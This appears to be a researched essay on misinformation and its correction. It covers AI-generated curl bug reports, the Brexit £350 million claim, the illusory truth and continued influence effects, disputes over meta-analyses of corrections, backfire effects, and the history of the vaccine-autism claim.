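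AI now does part of the checking as well. Reporters can get a working demonstration, once a difficult part of their job, with "a prompt or two", and automated reviewers look over proposed changes to curl's code alongside human ones. But the AI tools remain poor at telling a vulnerability from a harmless bug, and the repairs they propose usually need human work. They also write too much. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, complained of a 736-line report that would have fitted into 20 lines, and *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* points out that long reports take up maintainers' time whether or not the flaw is real. The maintainers still decide what counts as a vulnerability. They took several days to reach a first verdict on the scanner's 45 claims, and eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about it.

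## The £350 million bus: a slogan against an explanation

The curl maintainers struggled because each check took so long. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the official check on the campaign's best-known number, £350 million, took only six days and was finished nine weeks before the vote, but many people still believed the number.

Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the EU, put the claim about funding Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on the side of a bus: "We send the EU £350 million a week, let's fund our NHS instead." Ten years later, in *Brexit* (2026), the fact-checking charity Full Fact was still answering readers' questions about the slogan.

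### Thirteen words and the answer to them

The slogan is 13 words long, and a correct account needs at least three numbers. The slogan's number came from 2014, the latest year with final figures, when Britain's contribution under the ordinary budget rules was £19.1 billion, or £367 million a week. But before paying, the Treasury deducted a rebate that Margaret Thatcher had negotiated. British public bodies also received EU money for farming and other purposes. City AM's *EU referendum* gives the yearly totals.

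| Britain's contribution, 2014 | £ billion a year | £ million a week |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, before the rebate | 19.1 | 367 |
| After the rebate | 14.7 | 283 |
| Net of EU payments to British public bodies | 9.9 | 190 |

Vote Leave always used £350 million, while £190 million was only one of several defensible net figures. The European Commission also counts what it pays to private organisations in Britain, and City AM's *Calculator* put its figure at £137 million a week. The Institute for Fiscal Studies said £175 million. Full Fact (2016) said that Britain sent £250 million and got about £85 million back, which leaves £165 million. These sources used different years and definitions, but a voter who heard all four net figures could easily have concluded that nobody knew the true one.

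Full Fact's version is only 22 words long, so a correct statement can be short. Explaining why one number is right and the other is wrong takes more words.

### Official verdicts and public belief

The MP Norman Lamb complained to the UK Statistics Authority, the independent watchdog for official figures, on 15 April 2016. On 21 April the Authority concluded that the slogan's use of the gross figure was "potentially misleading". Vote Leave kept using the figure, and on 27 May the UK Statistics Authority (2016) called this misleading and said it "undermines trust in official statistics". The same day, its chair, Sir Andrew Dilnot, told Vote Leave's campaign director, Dominic Cummings, that Britain did not pay £19.1 billion to the EU each year (Dilnot (2016), in *Letter from Sir Andrew Dilnot to Dominic Cummings*). When Boris Johnson, by then foreign secretary, used the figure again in September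 2017, Dilnot's successor called it "a clear misuse of official statistics" (Norgrove (2017), in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to Foreign Secretary*).

Ipsos polled people about the claim between 11 and 14 June 2016, just before the vote, and 78% had heard it (What UK Thinks, *Have you heard of the claim that Britain sends £350 million*, 2016). Asked whether it was true, 47% said yes, 39% said no and 14% did not know (What UK Thinks, 2016).

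More than two years later, 67% of people in another survey had heard of the claim, and of those, 42% thought it was true and 36% thought it was false, according to King's College London's *Public wrong on key facts around Brexit and impact of EU membership*. Among Labour supporters, 65% of those who backed Leave believed the claim, compared with 20% of those who backed Remain, according to *Brexit misperceptions* (2018) from the Policy Institute at King's College London.

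The two surveys sampled people differently, so the fall from 47% to 42% may not reflect a real change in belief. The surveys also don't show that the rebuttals failed, since nobody knows how many people would have believed the claim without them. Both questions left out the words "gross" and "net", so some people who said "true" may have had the gross figure in mind.

### Why the rebuttal was weak

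Anyone who corrected the number had to concede that Britain did pay the EU a lot of money. ITV News' *When £350m for the NHS isn't £350m for the NHS* (2016) suggested that Vote Leave could have written "Let's give our NHS the £190 million the EU takes each week" instead. That is still a good slogan for leaving. Few people have a feel for the difference between £190 million and £350 million, and a voter who objects to the larger sum will probably object to the smaller one too.

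The correction also kept the conversation on payments to Brussels, as Cummings had planned. He said in a 2021 interview that the figure was meant to "drive the Remain campaign and the people running it crazy", and that it got everyone discussing the balance sheet (Woodcock (2021), in *Brexit might have been a mistake, says Vote Leave supremo Dominic Cummings*). The journalist John Rentoul thought that it worked, because the more Remain campaigners denounced the slogan, the more they drew attention to a core Leave argument (Rentoul (2019), in *Did Dominic Cummings ever know what he was doing?*).

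The explanation also needed terms that most voters had no reason to know, such as "rebate". According to The Conversation's *The UK's EU rebate explained*, the rebate was roughly 66% of the gap between what Britain paid in and what it got back, and it varied with national income, VAT receipts and the exchange rate.

Even specialists got confused about the rebate. In April 2016 Cummings appeared before the Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2016). Its chair, Andrew Tyrie, who had once worked at the Treasury, explained that the rebate never left the country. Cummings answered that official statisticians listed £19.1 billion as "debited", and that anybody who sees a debit on a bank statement knows the money has gone. Tyrie was right about the cash, but the bank statement is easier to picture. Tyrie also put the rebate at £6 billion, though it was £4.4 billion in the 2014 figures. Cummings's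 guess of £3 billion or £4 billion was closer.

### The case for the gross figure

Vote Leave's defenders had a serious argument about control. The EU decided how to spend the money that came back to Britain, and a British government might have spent it differently. The Spectator (2017) compared this with tax, arguing that people don't subtract the public services they receive when they talk about the tax they pay, because they did not choose how the government would spend it. Vote Leave did not entirely hide the returning money, since one of its leaflets said that Britain got back less than half (Full Fact, *Vote Leave "facts" leaflet*).

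The control argument works for the farm subsidies, but not for the rebate, which Britain kept and could already spend as it liked. Cummings replied that the rebate was never secure, because Britain had to negotiate over it with the Commission. That is a reason to worry about future payments, but it does not make "we send" true. By the control argument, the figure for 2014 should have been about £283 million a week.

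The second half of the slogan also conflicted with another Vote Leave promise. The campaign had told farmers they would get at least as much as they were getting from the EU, and it could not spend that money on hospitals as well. Cummings told the MPs that savings on regulation and public procurement would more than cover the difference. When Tyrie asked how large those savings would be, Cummings said he did not know and guessed tens of billions.

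Whether the NHS eventually got the money is hard to answer briefly. In 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May announced a funding increase for NHS England that would reach £394 million a week by 2023/24, and linked it to the end of payments to the EU. Full Fact points out that the economic costs of leaving were expected to outweigh those savings, and that NHS spending had already been rising for decades.

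### The effect on the vote

Between 17 and 22 June 2016, the polling company Savanta asked people how the claim had affected their vote. 37% said it made them more likely to vote Leave, 16% said it made them more likely to vote Remain, and 46% said it made no difference (What UK Thinks' *Has the claim that if we left the EU, we could save* (2016)). These answers are weak evidence of the claim's effect, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and a committed Leave voter might say "more likely" simply to endorse the argument.

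Campaigners on both sides thought the £350 million claim mattered a great deal. In *Dominic Cummings*, an essay on how Leave won, Cummings wrote that his research and the close result strongly suggested Leave would have lost without it. He also quoted Andrew Cooper, the Remain campaign's director of strategy, as saying that its power "can't be overstated". Both men had reasons to think so, since Cummings had run the winning campaign and Cooper had lost to it. Cummings also warned that winners often misunderstand why they won, and that Leave might have won regardless of his ideas.

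Remain would have won the referendum if about 600,000 Leave voters had switched sides. With a margin that small, the slogan could have been decisive, but so could many other things, and there is no way to test what the result would have been without it.

### What repetition does to belief

Vote Leave distributed about 125 million leaflets and nearly a billion digital adverts, by Cummings's count, though not all of them carried the £350 million claim. Psychologists have studied the effect of such repetition since 1977, when Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave students lists of 60 plausible statements, some true and some false. In three sessions two weeks apart, the students rated from 1 to 7 how likely each statement was to be true. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. Average ratings of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6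 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about the same.

This is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes the simpler design that most later experiments use. Participants read a set of statements, usually trivia, and later judge a mixture of old and new ones.

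The largest summary so far, by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The measure g is

g = (average rating of repeated statements − average rating of new ones) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings.

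If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.37 moves the average by just over half a point, about as much as Hasher's students moved. If ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. That could sway someone who was undecided, but would seldom change the mind of someone who was sure.

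The figure of 0.37 includes a correction for small studies, which tend to report larger effects, perhaps because those with weak results go unpublished. Without the correction, the average was 0.57, according to the supplement (Ye, Attali and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta-Analysis of the Evidence for an Illusory Truth Effect*). Henderson and colleagues had earlier abandoned their own meta-analysis because so many older papers left out the numbers needed to calculate an effect. Ye and colleagues filled such gaps with estimates, and the uncorrected average ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 depending on the values they used. So repetition probably raises belief on average, but the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

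The effect also varies a lot between experiments, depending partly on the type of statement, how long people first see it, what experimenters ask them to do with it, and what they are told about whether it is true. When participants got no information about truth, the effect was 0.43. When experimenters told them after the first reading which statements were false, it reversed to −0.90, meaning that participants rated those statements as less true than new ones. Simply labelling a statement "false" did not reliably reduce the effect. These last two results are based on only seven and five effect sizes respectively, so neither is secure.

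The timing of a warning may also matter. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* pointed to experiments in which a warning helped if people received it when they first encountered the statements, but not if they received it only when they judged them. The same reviewer noted that repeating a falsehood to debunk it does not always backfire. Remain's denials may therefore have done more to keep people talking about the number than to make them believe it.

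Researchers disagree about whether knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew enough to reject them, such as one that called the pleated skirt worn by Scots a sari. They proposed that people often judge a statement by how easy it is to process, without checking it against what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reopened the question. Part of the disagreement is over what "protect" means. If repetition raises somebody's rating from 2 to 2.5 on a six-point scale, knowledge has not stopped the effect, but the person still thinks the statement is false.

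The dispute may matter little for the bus, because few voters knew the budget figures. People in the 2018 survey typically guessed that 16% of British residents had been born in other EU countries, when the true figure was 6%. But repetition cannot fully explain belief in the £350 million claim. Leave and Remain supporters both heard it repeatedly, yet the share of Labour supporters who believed it still differed by 45 percentage points between the two sides.

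### About five words

The writer Raymond Arnold has argued that the more people you need to coordinate, the less you can tell them. You can talk to one colleague for three hours every working day, or about 4.3 million words a year. Ten people might read a couple of books for you, and a thousand might read one blog post. With many thousands, you have about five words. Arnold said that his numbers were rough or made up, and that he was describing what happens when nobody makes a special effort to get a longer message across. Religions make that effort, and get millions of people to recite long texts.

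*You get about how many words exactly* objected that Arnold asserts the number five without showing where it comes from, or whether it could be off by a factor of two or a hundred. Arnold later linked the number to working memory, which he thought could hold three to seven familiar ideas at once.

The bus is a counterexample to Arnold's claim if we take the claim literally, because most of the country had heard that Britain sent £350 million a week to the EU, which is nine words. The slogan fits better if we count ideas instead of words, since it comes down to the EU, £350 million a week and the NHS. Spreading even that much also took an expensive campaign, and Arnold was writing about getting people to act together, which is harder than getting them to remember a number.

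Vote Leave's own message is a better test. According to Cummings, the campaign specifically pledged an extra £100 million a week for the NHS, not £350 million, but that detail largely disappeared. In August 2017 the polling company Opinium asked people whether they had believed that the £350 million would go to the NHS, and more than a third of Leave voters said they had (PoliticalBetting's *New polling finds that more than a third of Leave voters believed* (2017)). One in five Leave voters still expected it. Vote Leave's qualification was lost just as the refuters' qualifications were, although the campaign had less reason to mind.

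People with a true claim can use the same methods. Repetition raises ratings of true statements as well as false ones, and Vote Leave could have painted £190 million on its bus in an equally short slogan. But a truthful campaigner has less choice, because the number has to be the real one and there may be no short way to state the truth. The benefits of EU membership were hard to fit into a slogan. ONS (2016), the national statistics office, warned that no budget figure captured the full costs and benefits, which were complex and difficult to quantify.

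Cummings thought this was a poor excuse for losing. He wrote that before the vote, Remain's leaders had expected to win largely because the status quo is easier to defend than a complicated change. He estimated that about a fifth of voters disliked the EU but worried about what leaving would do to jobs and living standards. Remain could also have used a short slogan, such as "Don't risk your job", to reach them.

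## The warehouse fire experiments: what a correction does to a belief

The polls about the £350 million bus could not show whether the rebuttals had worked. Psychologists can test corrections directly by giving everyone a claim and only some people a correction, meaning a message that something they heard earlier is false. The best-known experiments of this kind are about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert described two of them in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) and published a fuller article the next year.

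### A closet that was empty after all

Johnson and Seifert gave 61 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In the fourth message, a fire captain suggests a short circuit in a closet started the fire. In the fifth, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. The next messages describe thick, oily smoke, intense heat, several explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. In the eleventh, the investigator says the closet had actually been empty.

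A second group read the same story without the correction. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty, and their story mentioned the paint and gas cylinders only as goods on sale in a shop across the street.

The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task and then filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts from the messages, and ten required an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A coder counted the answers that drew on paint, gas or careless storage, without knowing which version each student had read.

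Students who saw no correction gave 3.88 such answers on average, and those who saw it gave 3.40. The difference was not statistically significant, even though 80% of the students who saw the correction remembered it. The third group averaged only 1.13, although 80% of those students remembered what the shop sold. So students reasoned from paint and gas when the story had made them a cause of the fire, not merely because they had them in mind.

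Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, the tendency to keep reasoning from a claim after a correction. In the 1994 article, Johnson and Seifert reported that it made no difference whether the correction came immediately or several messages later.

When asked directly what caused the fire, however, only 13% of the students blamed the paint and gas, so they had not simply gone on believing the claim. Some of their other answers were also defensible. A stationery warehouse contains little that explodes, and oily smoke is evidence of oil paint whatever the investigator says later, so a careful reader might suspect that his second message was the mistaken one.

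### Why readers kept using the claim

One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. Without the paint and gas, nothing accounts for the smoke or the explosions, and people may prefer a discredited cause to none. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause.

Johnson and Seifert tested this on 81 more students. Some received the correction with a new message, in which firefighters found gasoline-soaked rags near the bales of paper and several suspicious empty drums.

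| What the students read | Paint-and-gas inferences | Arson inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet throughout, with signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone had almost no effect. When students had arson as a replacement explanation, they drew on the paint and gas to explain the fire nearly as rarely as students who had never heard that those materials were in the closet. They still remembered the materials, and mentioned them directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times in the group that never heard of them.

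The other main explanation is that people may store both the claim and the correction in memory but recall the claim more easily. A question about toxic fumes reminds them of the paint because it is familiar, while remembering the correction takes more effort.

The fire experiments give this account limited support. When asked, 95% of the students who got only the correction could recall it, compared with 75% of those who also read about arson. Yet the arson group relied less on the claim. Still, students who could recall the correction when asked may not have thought of it while explaining the fumes.

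*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for the memory account. In the first experiment, 351 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 true and 24 false headlines. They then saw corrections of most of the false ones, and rated all the headlines again immediately and a week later. Belief in the false headlines rose again over the week, and it rose more the more people stopped recognizing them as corrected. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since someone who believes a headline again may assume that nobody corrected it.

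Both explanations may be true, since an alternative cause can fill the gap and also give people something specific to remember in place of the claim. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, a correction that mentioned the claim only vaguely and offered no alternative had no effect. A correction that addressed the claim directly reduced references to it by an average of 1.92 without an alternative and 2.53 with one. A plain denial can therefore work better than it did in the warehouse experiments if people can tell which claim it denies.

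Connor Desai (2018), in *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, replicated the effect in some stories but not in others, and argued that psychologists had built a general claim on a small set of unrealistic scenarios. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, included a group who met the claim only in the correction. This group referred to the claim about as often as people who had read the claim first and the correction afterwards, so some of what looks like lingering belief may only show that the correction mentioned the claim.

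### How much a correction removes and how much it leaves

Researchers measure the success of a correction in two ways, and much of the disagreement about whether corrections work comes from confusing them:

correction effect = belief after the claim − belief after the correction

persistence effect = belief after the correction − belief before the claim.

Suppose a woman rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that a certain vitamin prevents colds. She starts at 2, rises to 7 after reading a false article, and falls to 4 after reading a correction. The correction effect is the 3 points she dropped after the correction, which is 60% of the 5 points the article had added. The persistence effect is the 2 points that remain above her starting rating. Her ratings support both the claim that corrections work very well and the claim that misinformation survives correction.

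When researchers haven't measured belief beforehand, they compare groups. In the first warehouse experiment, the correction effect was 3.88 − 3.40 = 0.48 inferences, and the persistence effect was 3.40 − 1.13 = 2.27. The correction removed about 17% of the claim's influence, far less than in the vitamin example.

### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of attempts to correct false claims about science, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They combined 205 effect sizes from 74 research reports. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. They concluded that such attempts "were, on average, not successful". They later found mistakes in their coding, and the revised average is 0.11, which is still not clearly different from zero.

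Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from pooling two different kinds of effect. Chan and Albarracín had averaged correction effects, counted as positive, with persistence effects, counted as negative. For the woman and her vitamin, this gives (3 − 2) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If her final rating had been 4.5, both effects would have been 2.5 and the average zero, even though the correction would have removed half of what the article had added.

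Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. Simmons averaged the two kinds of result separately and got 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that corrections removed a little over half of the damage. But most of the experiments measured only one of the two effects, and Simmons warned against citing either number because the studies behind each average differ so much.

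Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, gave the correction effect as d = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. They said they had never suggested that corrections do nothing. To them, debunking a claim means removing the misconception, so a correction that leaves much of it in place has not debunked the claim. They had planned the study to find out which corrections work better, and pooling let them use every experiment, even though only 28% reported both effects.

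Their best argument is about unpublished studies. Suspiciously few of the published correction effects are weak, as if researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the failures. The persistence effects seem to have the opposite problem, with too few cases where the misinformation left little trace. If so, 0.39 is probably too high. Pooling the two sets made the data look more balanced, but it does not clarify what the average means.

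Butler and colleagues are right about the sentence that started the dispute. An average near zero meant that correction and persistence were about equally large, and most readers would take "not successful" to mean something much worse. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reproduced the main result from the original data and code, so the arithmetic was not the issue. But Chan and Albarracín are right that a correction effect alone can hide how much of the false belief is left.

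The two sides also disagreed about how many researchers had been misled. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 later papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections are ineffective. Chan and Albarracín went through the same papers and accepted only six. They excused several that had repeated the "debunking" result, including one whose author wrote that debunking is "rarely effective at best", which is hard to read as anything but a claim that corrections seldom work. Despite the dispute, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of the critics, both signed a joint statement two weeks after the exchange appeared, by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

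An earlier meta-analysis, by Chan, Albarracín and two colleagues in 2017, analyzed the effects separately and found much larger correction effects, between 1.14 and 1.33. More detailed rebuttals were associated with larger correction effects but also with more persistence. Both effects can grow together if the original claim was more convincing. If the woman's belief had risen to 9 instead of 7 and then fallen to 5, the correction effect would have been 4 and the persistence effect 3, both a point higher than before. Researchers may write their most detailed rebuttals for the most persuasive claims. The finding comes from comparing different studies, so it does not show that adding detail makes a false belief last longer.

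### The backfire effect

For several years, many people thought that corrections could be worse than useless. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had students read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, with or without a correction. In a few cases, the correction seemed to strengthen the false belief among the people most inclined to hold it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

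Nyhan's *Corrections research in Washington Post* quotes a newspaper report's figures for the most famous case, which concerned Iraq. Among conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims, 34% thought that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the 2003 invasion, compared with 64% of those who also read that an official investigation had found no such weapons.

*Biased information as anti-information*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that the first study had only about 130 participants, split into at least four groups, and that only some of them were conservatives. Later attempts to find the backfire effect mostly failed. In 2017 Kathryn Haglin repeated Nyhan and Reifler's flu vaccination study and found no backfire. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues where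 backfire seemed most likely, and found it on none of them.

In another version of the theory, a correction could strengthen belief in a false claim by making it more familiar, since corrections usually repeat the claim and repetition makes statements seem truer. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried and failed to reproduce a 2017 result of this kind. Wahlheim and colleagues describe a study by Swire-Thompson and others in which belief in false statements recovered over the month after a correction but never rose above its original level. Repeating a claim to refute it is therefore unlikely to strengthen belief in it, at least among people who have already heard it.

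A bad rebuttal could still strengthen a belief for a rational reason. *Biased information as anti-information* gives a worked example in which a campaigner knows ten arguments for some conclusion and tells you the best four. Arguments vary in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, around an average of 1.05 if the conclusion is true and 0.95 if it is false. The four you hear score between 1.07 and 1.10. They should make you less confident, even though each is above average whether or not the conclusion is true, because the best four out of ten would probably have been better if it were true. The odds in its favour fall to 40% of what they were. If the campaigner knew only six arguments, the same four would raise the odds by 29%.

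An audience may reasonably assume that a refuter's lazy answer is the best one available. The calculation shows only that this could happen, and the large experiments suggest that it rarely does with ordinary corrections.

### How long corrections last

Most of these experiments measured belief soon after the correction. During the 2020 American election season, Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran eight experiments with 17,629 participants and measured their beliefs again later. They reported that 66% of the effect of a fact-check on belief remained after one week, and 50% after more than two weeks.

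Both numbers were wrong because they came from an earlier draft and nobody had recalculated them when the analysis changed. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* puts the share at 49% after one week and 34% after more than two. The second figure is so uncertain that the true share could be zero. Of the six false claims followed for that long, only one still had a detectable correction effect, and that effect had barely faded.

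If these figures held in the vitamin example and uncorrected readers stayed at 7, the woman's rating would rise from 4 back to about 5.5 after a week and perhaps 6 after two. So someone who measures a correction's effect on the day they make it will greatly overestimate its lasting effect.

Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, found much the same pattern in two experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans. In the first, participants read real political claims along with fact-checks, and most of the effect had disappeared two weeks later. The second used two misleading claims from the 2024 presidential campaign: that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris supported defunding the police. After the fact-checks, some participants received "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate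 but did not repeat the corrections. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the fact-checks' effect normally weakened after five to seven days, but was more likely to last up to two weeks with reminders.

The success of such short reminders suggests that people had not entirely forgotten the corrections. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, attributes the problem to corrections no longer being "top of mind", which fits the memory account of the warehouse results. A reminder also takes much less work to write than a refutation. But somebody has to keep sending it to the people who saw the correction, which is easy in an experiment and much harder with newspaper readers. Two weeks is also short compared with the years a claim may circulate.

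### Corrected beliefs and unchanged attitudes

People can accept a correction and still dislike the person the false claim was about. In three experiments, the political scientist Thorson found that negative information about politicians continued to affect people's attitudes after they had stopped believing it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson called these lingering effects "belief echoes".

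The size of the gap depends partly on whether one expects a fact to change beliefs or feelings. In the 2020 experiments, fact-checks moved beliefs about 13 times as far as they moved feelings towards the people and institutions concerned. Feelings changed by an average of only 0.8 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. Most voters have many reasons for liking or disliking a politician, so one fact-check should not be expected to change their feelings much.

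Average attitudes can mislead in the same way as the pooled effects did. In one experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, participants read a false article that was either positive or negative about a hospital, and 216 of them then saw a correction. After the correction, those who had read the negative article still thought worse of the hospital, by 0.82 points. Those who had read the positive article also thought worse of it than they had at the start, by 0.80 points, perhaps because they held the false praise against it. Since one group's impression had moved in the direction of its article and the other's had moved against it, the average remaining effect was only 0.01 points, and the corrections seemed to have worked perfectly.

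*As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, offers an explanation for why negative claims still affect people after a correction. People draw wider conclusions from a claim, which corrections rarely address. Someone who reads that a mayor took a bribe may decide that she is greedy. A correction retracts the bribe but gives no evidence that she is generous. It leaves a gap like the one in the warehouse story, except that the reader has already filled this one with a judgment of her character. Corrections that explained why the claim was false worked better than bare denials, but they also lowered belief more than they repaired attitudes.

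Researchers have not settled how long such echoes last. Chae, Groeling and Song looked for them and found no lasting ones, so the echoes may fade along with the effect of the correction.

A refuter who wants to change an attitude may not need to mention the false claim. In three experiments, Calabrese and Albarracín (2023), in *Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it*, gave people false arguments for restricting genetically modified food. Some then read a correction, while others read about the benefits of such food. Both approaches reduced opposition by about the same amount. This "bypassing" saves the refuter from having to prove the claim false, but gives readers no particular reason to stop believing or repeating it.

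## The claim that vaccines cause autism: a claimant who does not stop

Experiments on corrections usually end after a few weeks, but the claim that vaccines cause autism has lasted nearly 29 years. A journal retracted the paper that launched it, the paper's main author lost his medical licence, and researchers searched the records of millions of children without finding a link. The claim still appeared again in November 2025, on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the country's main public health agency.

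### Twelve children

In February 1998 the British gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children with bowel complaints and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of them, a parent or doctor had linked the first signs to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield theorized that measles virus from the vaccine inflamed the gut and let harmful proteins reach the brain. He and his co-authors wrote that they had not proved a link, but at a press conference he recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

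Two CDC scientists, Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano, published the first rebuttal in the same issue as Wakefield's paper. The main flaws were easy to see. *Vaccine Safety*, a 2020 review, explains that Wakefield had not properly compared vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, and that the signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get the vaccine anyway.

Some children will therefore show the first signs of autism soon after vaccination by coincidence. Suppose that 540,000 children get the vaccine in a year, and that one in 200 of them, or 2,700, shows the first signs within the next 12 months. If the vaccine has no effect and the signs appear evenly over the year, 225 families will still notice them within a month of the injection. A parent in one of those families has an understandable reason to suspect the vaccine, and cannot tell from one child that the timing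 was chance.

These objections showed that Wakefield had not made his case, which is much easier than showing that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. To test that, Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002) compared 440,655 Danish children who had received the MMR vaccine with 96,648 who had not, and found no increase in autism. Their study included about 45,000 times as many children as Wakefield's twelve, but this ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in work, because Denmark already kept registers of vaccinations and diagnoses and nobody had to examine the children. Wakefield's team had performed colonoscopies on its twelve, so the original claim took a fair amount of work to make, though repeating it takes almost no effort.

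Exposing the paper itself took longer. In February 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in *The Sunday Times* that Wakefield had received money through lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers, and that some of the children in the study were connected to that case. Ten of the twelve co-authors then withdrew the paper's interpretation. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, began a hearing in July 2007 that sat for 217 days. In January 2010 it found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. *The Lancet* retracted the paper five days later, almost 12 years after publishing it, and in May the council struck Wakefield off the medical register. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, he had known that his own laboratory's results contradicted the measles theory.

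A believer could fairly reply that a dishonest paper may still reach a true conclusion. The hearing was about one doctor's conduct, and only studies of children could settle whether the vaccine was safe.

### From measles virus to mercury to aluminium

Suspicion had already spread to mercury while researchers were testing the MMR vaccine. *A Broken Trust*, a 2009 feature on the dispute, traces this to a 1997 law that required the US Food and Drug Administration to add up the mercury in the products it regulates. The agency found that some infants could receive 187.5 micrograms of ethylmercury by the age of six months from thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. That was above the federal limits for a different compound, methylmercury, but there was no limit for ethylmercury. In 1999 health officials and paediatricians called for the removal of thimerosal. *Autism spectrum disorders*, a medical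 review, describes this as a precaution taken without evidence of harm at those doses, but people could easily mistake it for an admission that thimerosal was harmful.

The MMR vaccine never contained thimerosal, so the mercury theory did not support Wakefield's. In 2003 Anders Hviid and colleagues compared Danish children who had received a vaccine containing thimerosal with children who had received the same vaccine without it. By 2001 manufacturers had removed thimerosal from routine childhood vaccines in the United States, apart from some flu vaccines, but autism diagnoses there kept rising.

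Campaigners then argued that children were getting too many vaccines too soon. To test this, DeStefano and colleagues (2013) counted the antigens, the substances that provoke an immune response, in the vaccines given to 256 children with autism and 752 without. They found no link between the number of antigens and autism. Children were getting more injections than in the late 1990s, but because vaccines had become more refined, the number of antigens they received by the age of two had fallen from several thousand to at most 315 in the 2013 schedule.

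The ingredient now blamed is aluminium, which manufacturers add to many vaccines to strengthen the immune response. In July 2025 Niels Andersson, Hviid and colleagues published a study of 50 conditions in about 1.2 million Danish children. They compared children who had received more aluminium by age two with children who had received less. Their employer, Statens Serum Institut, summarises the study in *Large Danish Study*. The table also includes a second, larger study of the MMR vaccine, from 2019, by Hviid and colleagues. A ratio below 1 means fewer diagnoses among the more exposed children.

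| Suspect | Study | Children | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine | Madsen and colleagues, 2002 | 537,303 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| MMR vaccine | Hviid and colleagues, 2019 | 657,461 | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |
| Mercury | Hviid and colleagues, 2003 | 467,450 | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Antigens, per 25 more | DeStefano and colleagues, 2013 | 1,008 | 0.999 (0.998 to 1.001) |
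| Aluminium, per milligram more | Andersson and colleagues, 2025 | 1,224,176 | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) |

The aluminium figure is for autism and other neurodevelopmental disorders together, and the rest are for autism.

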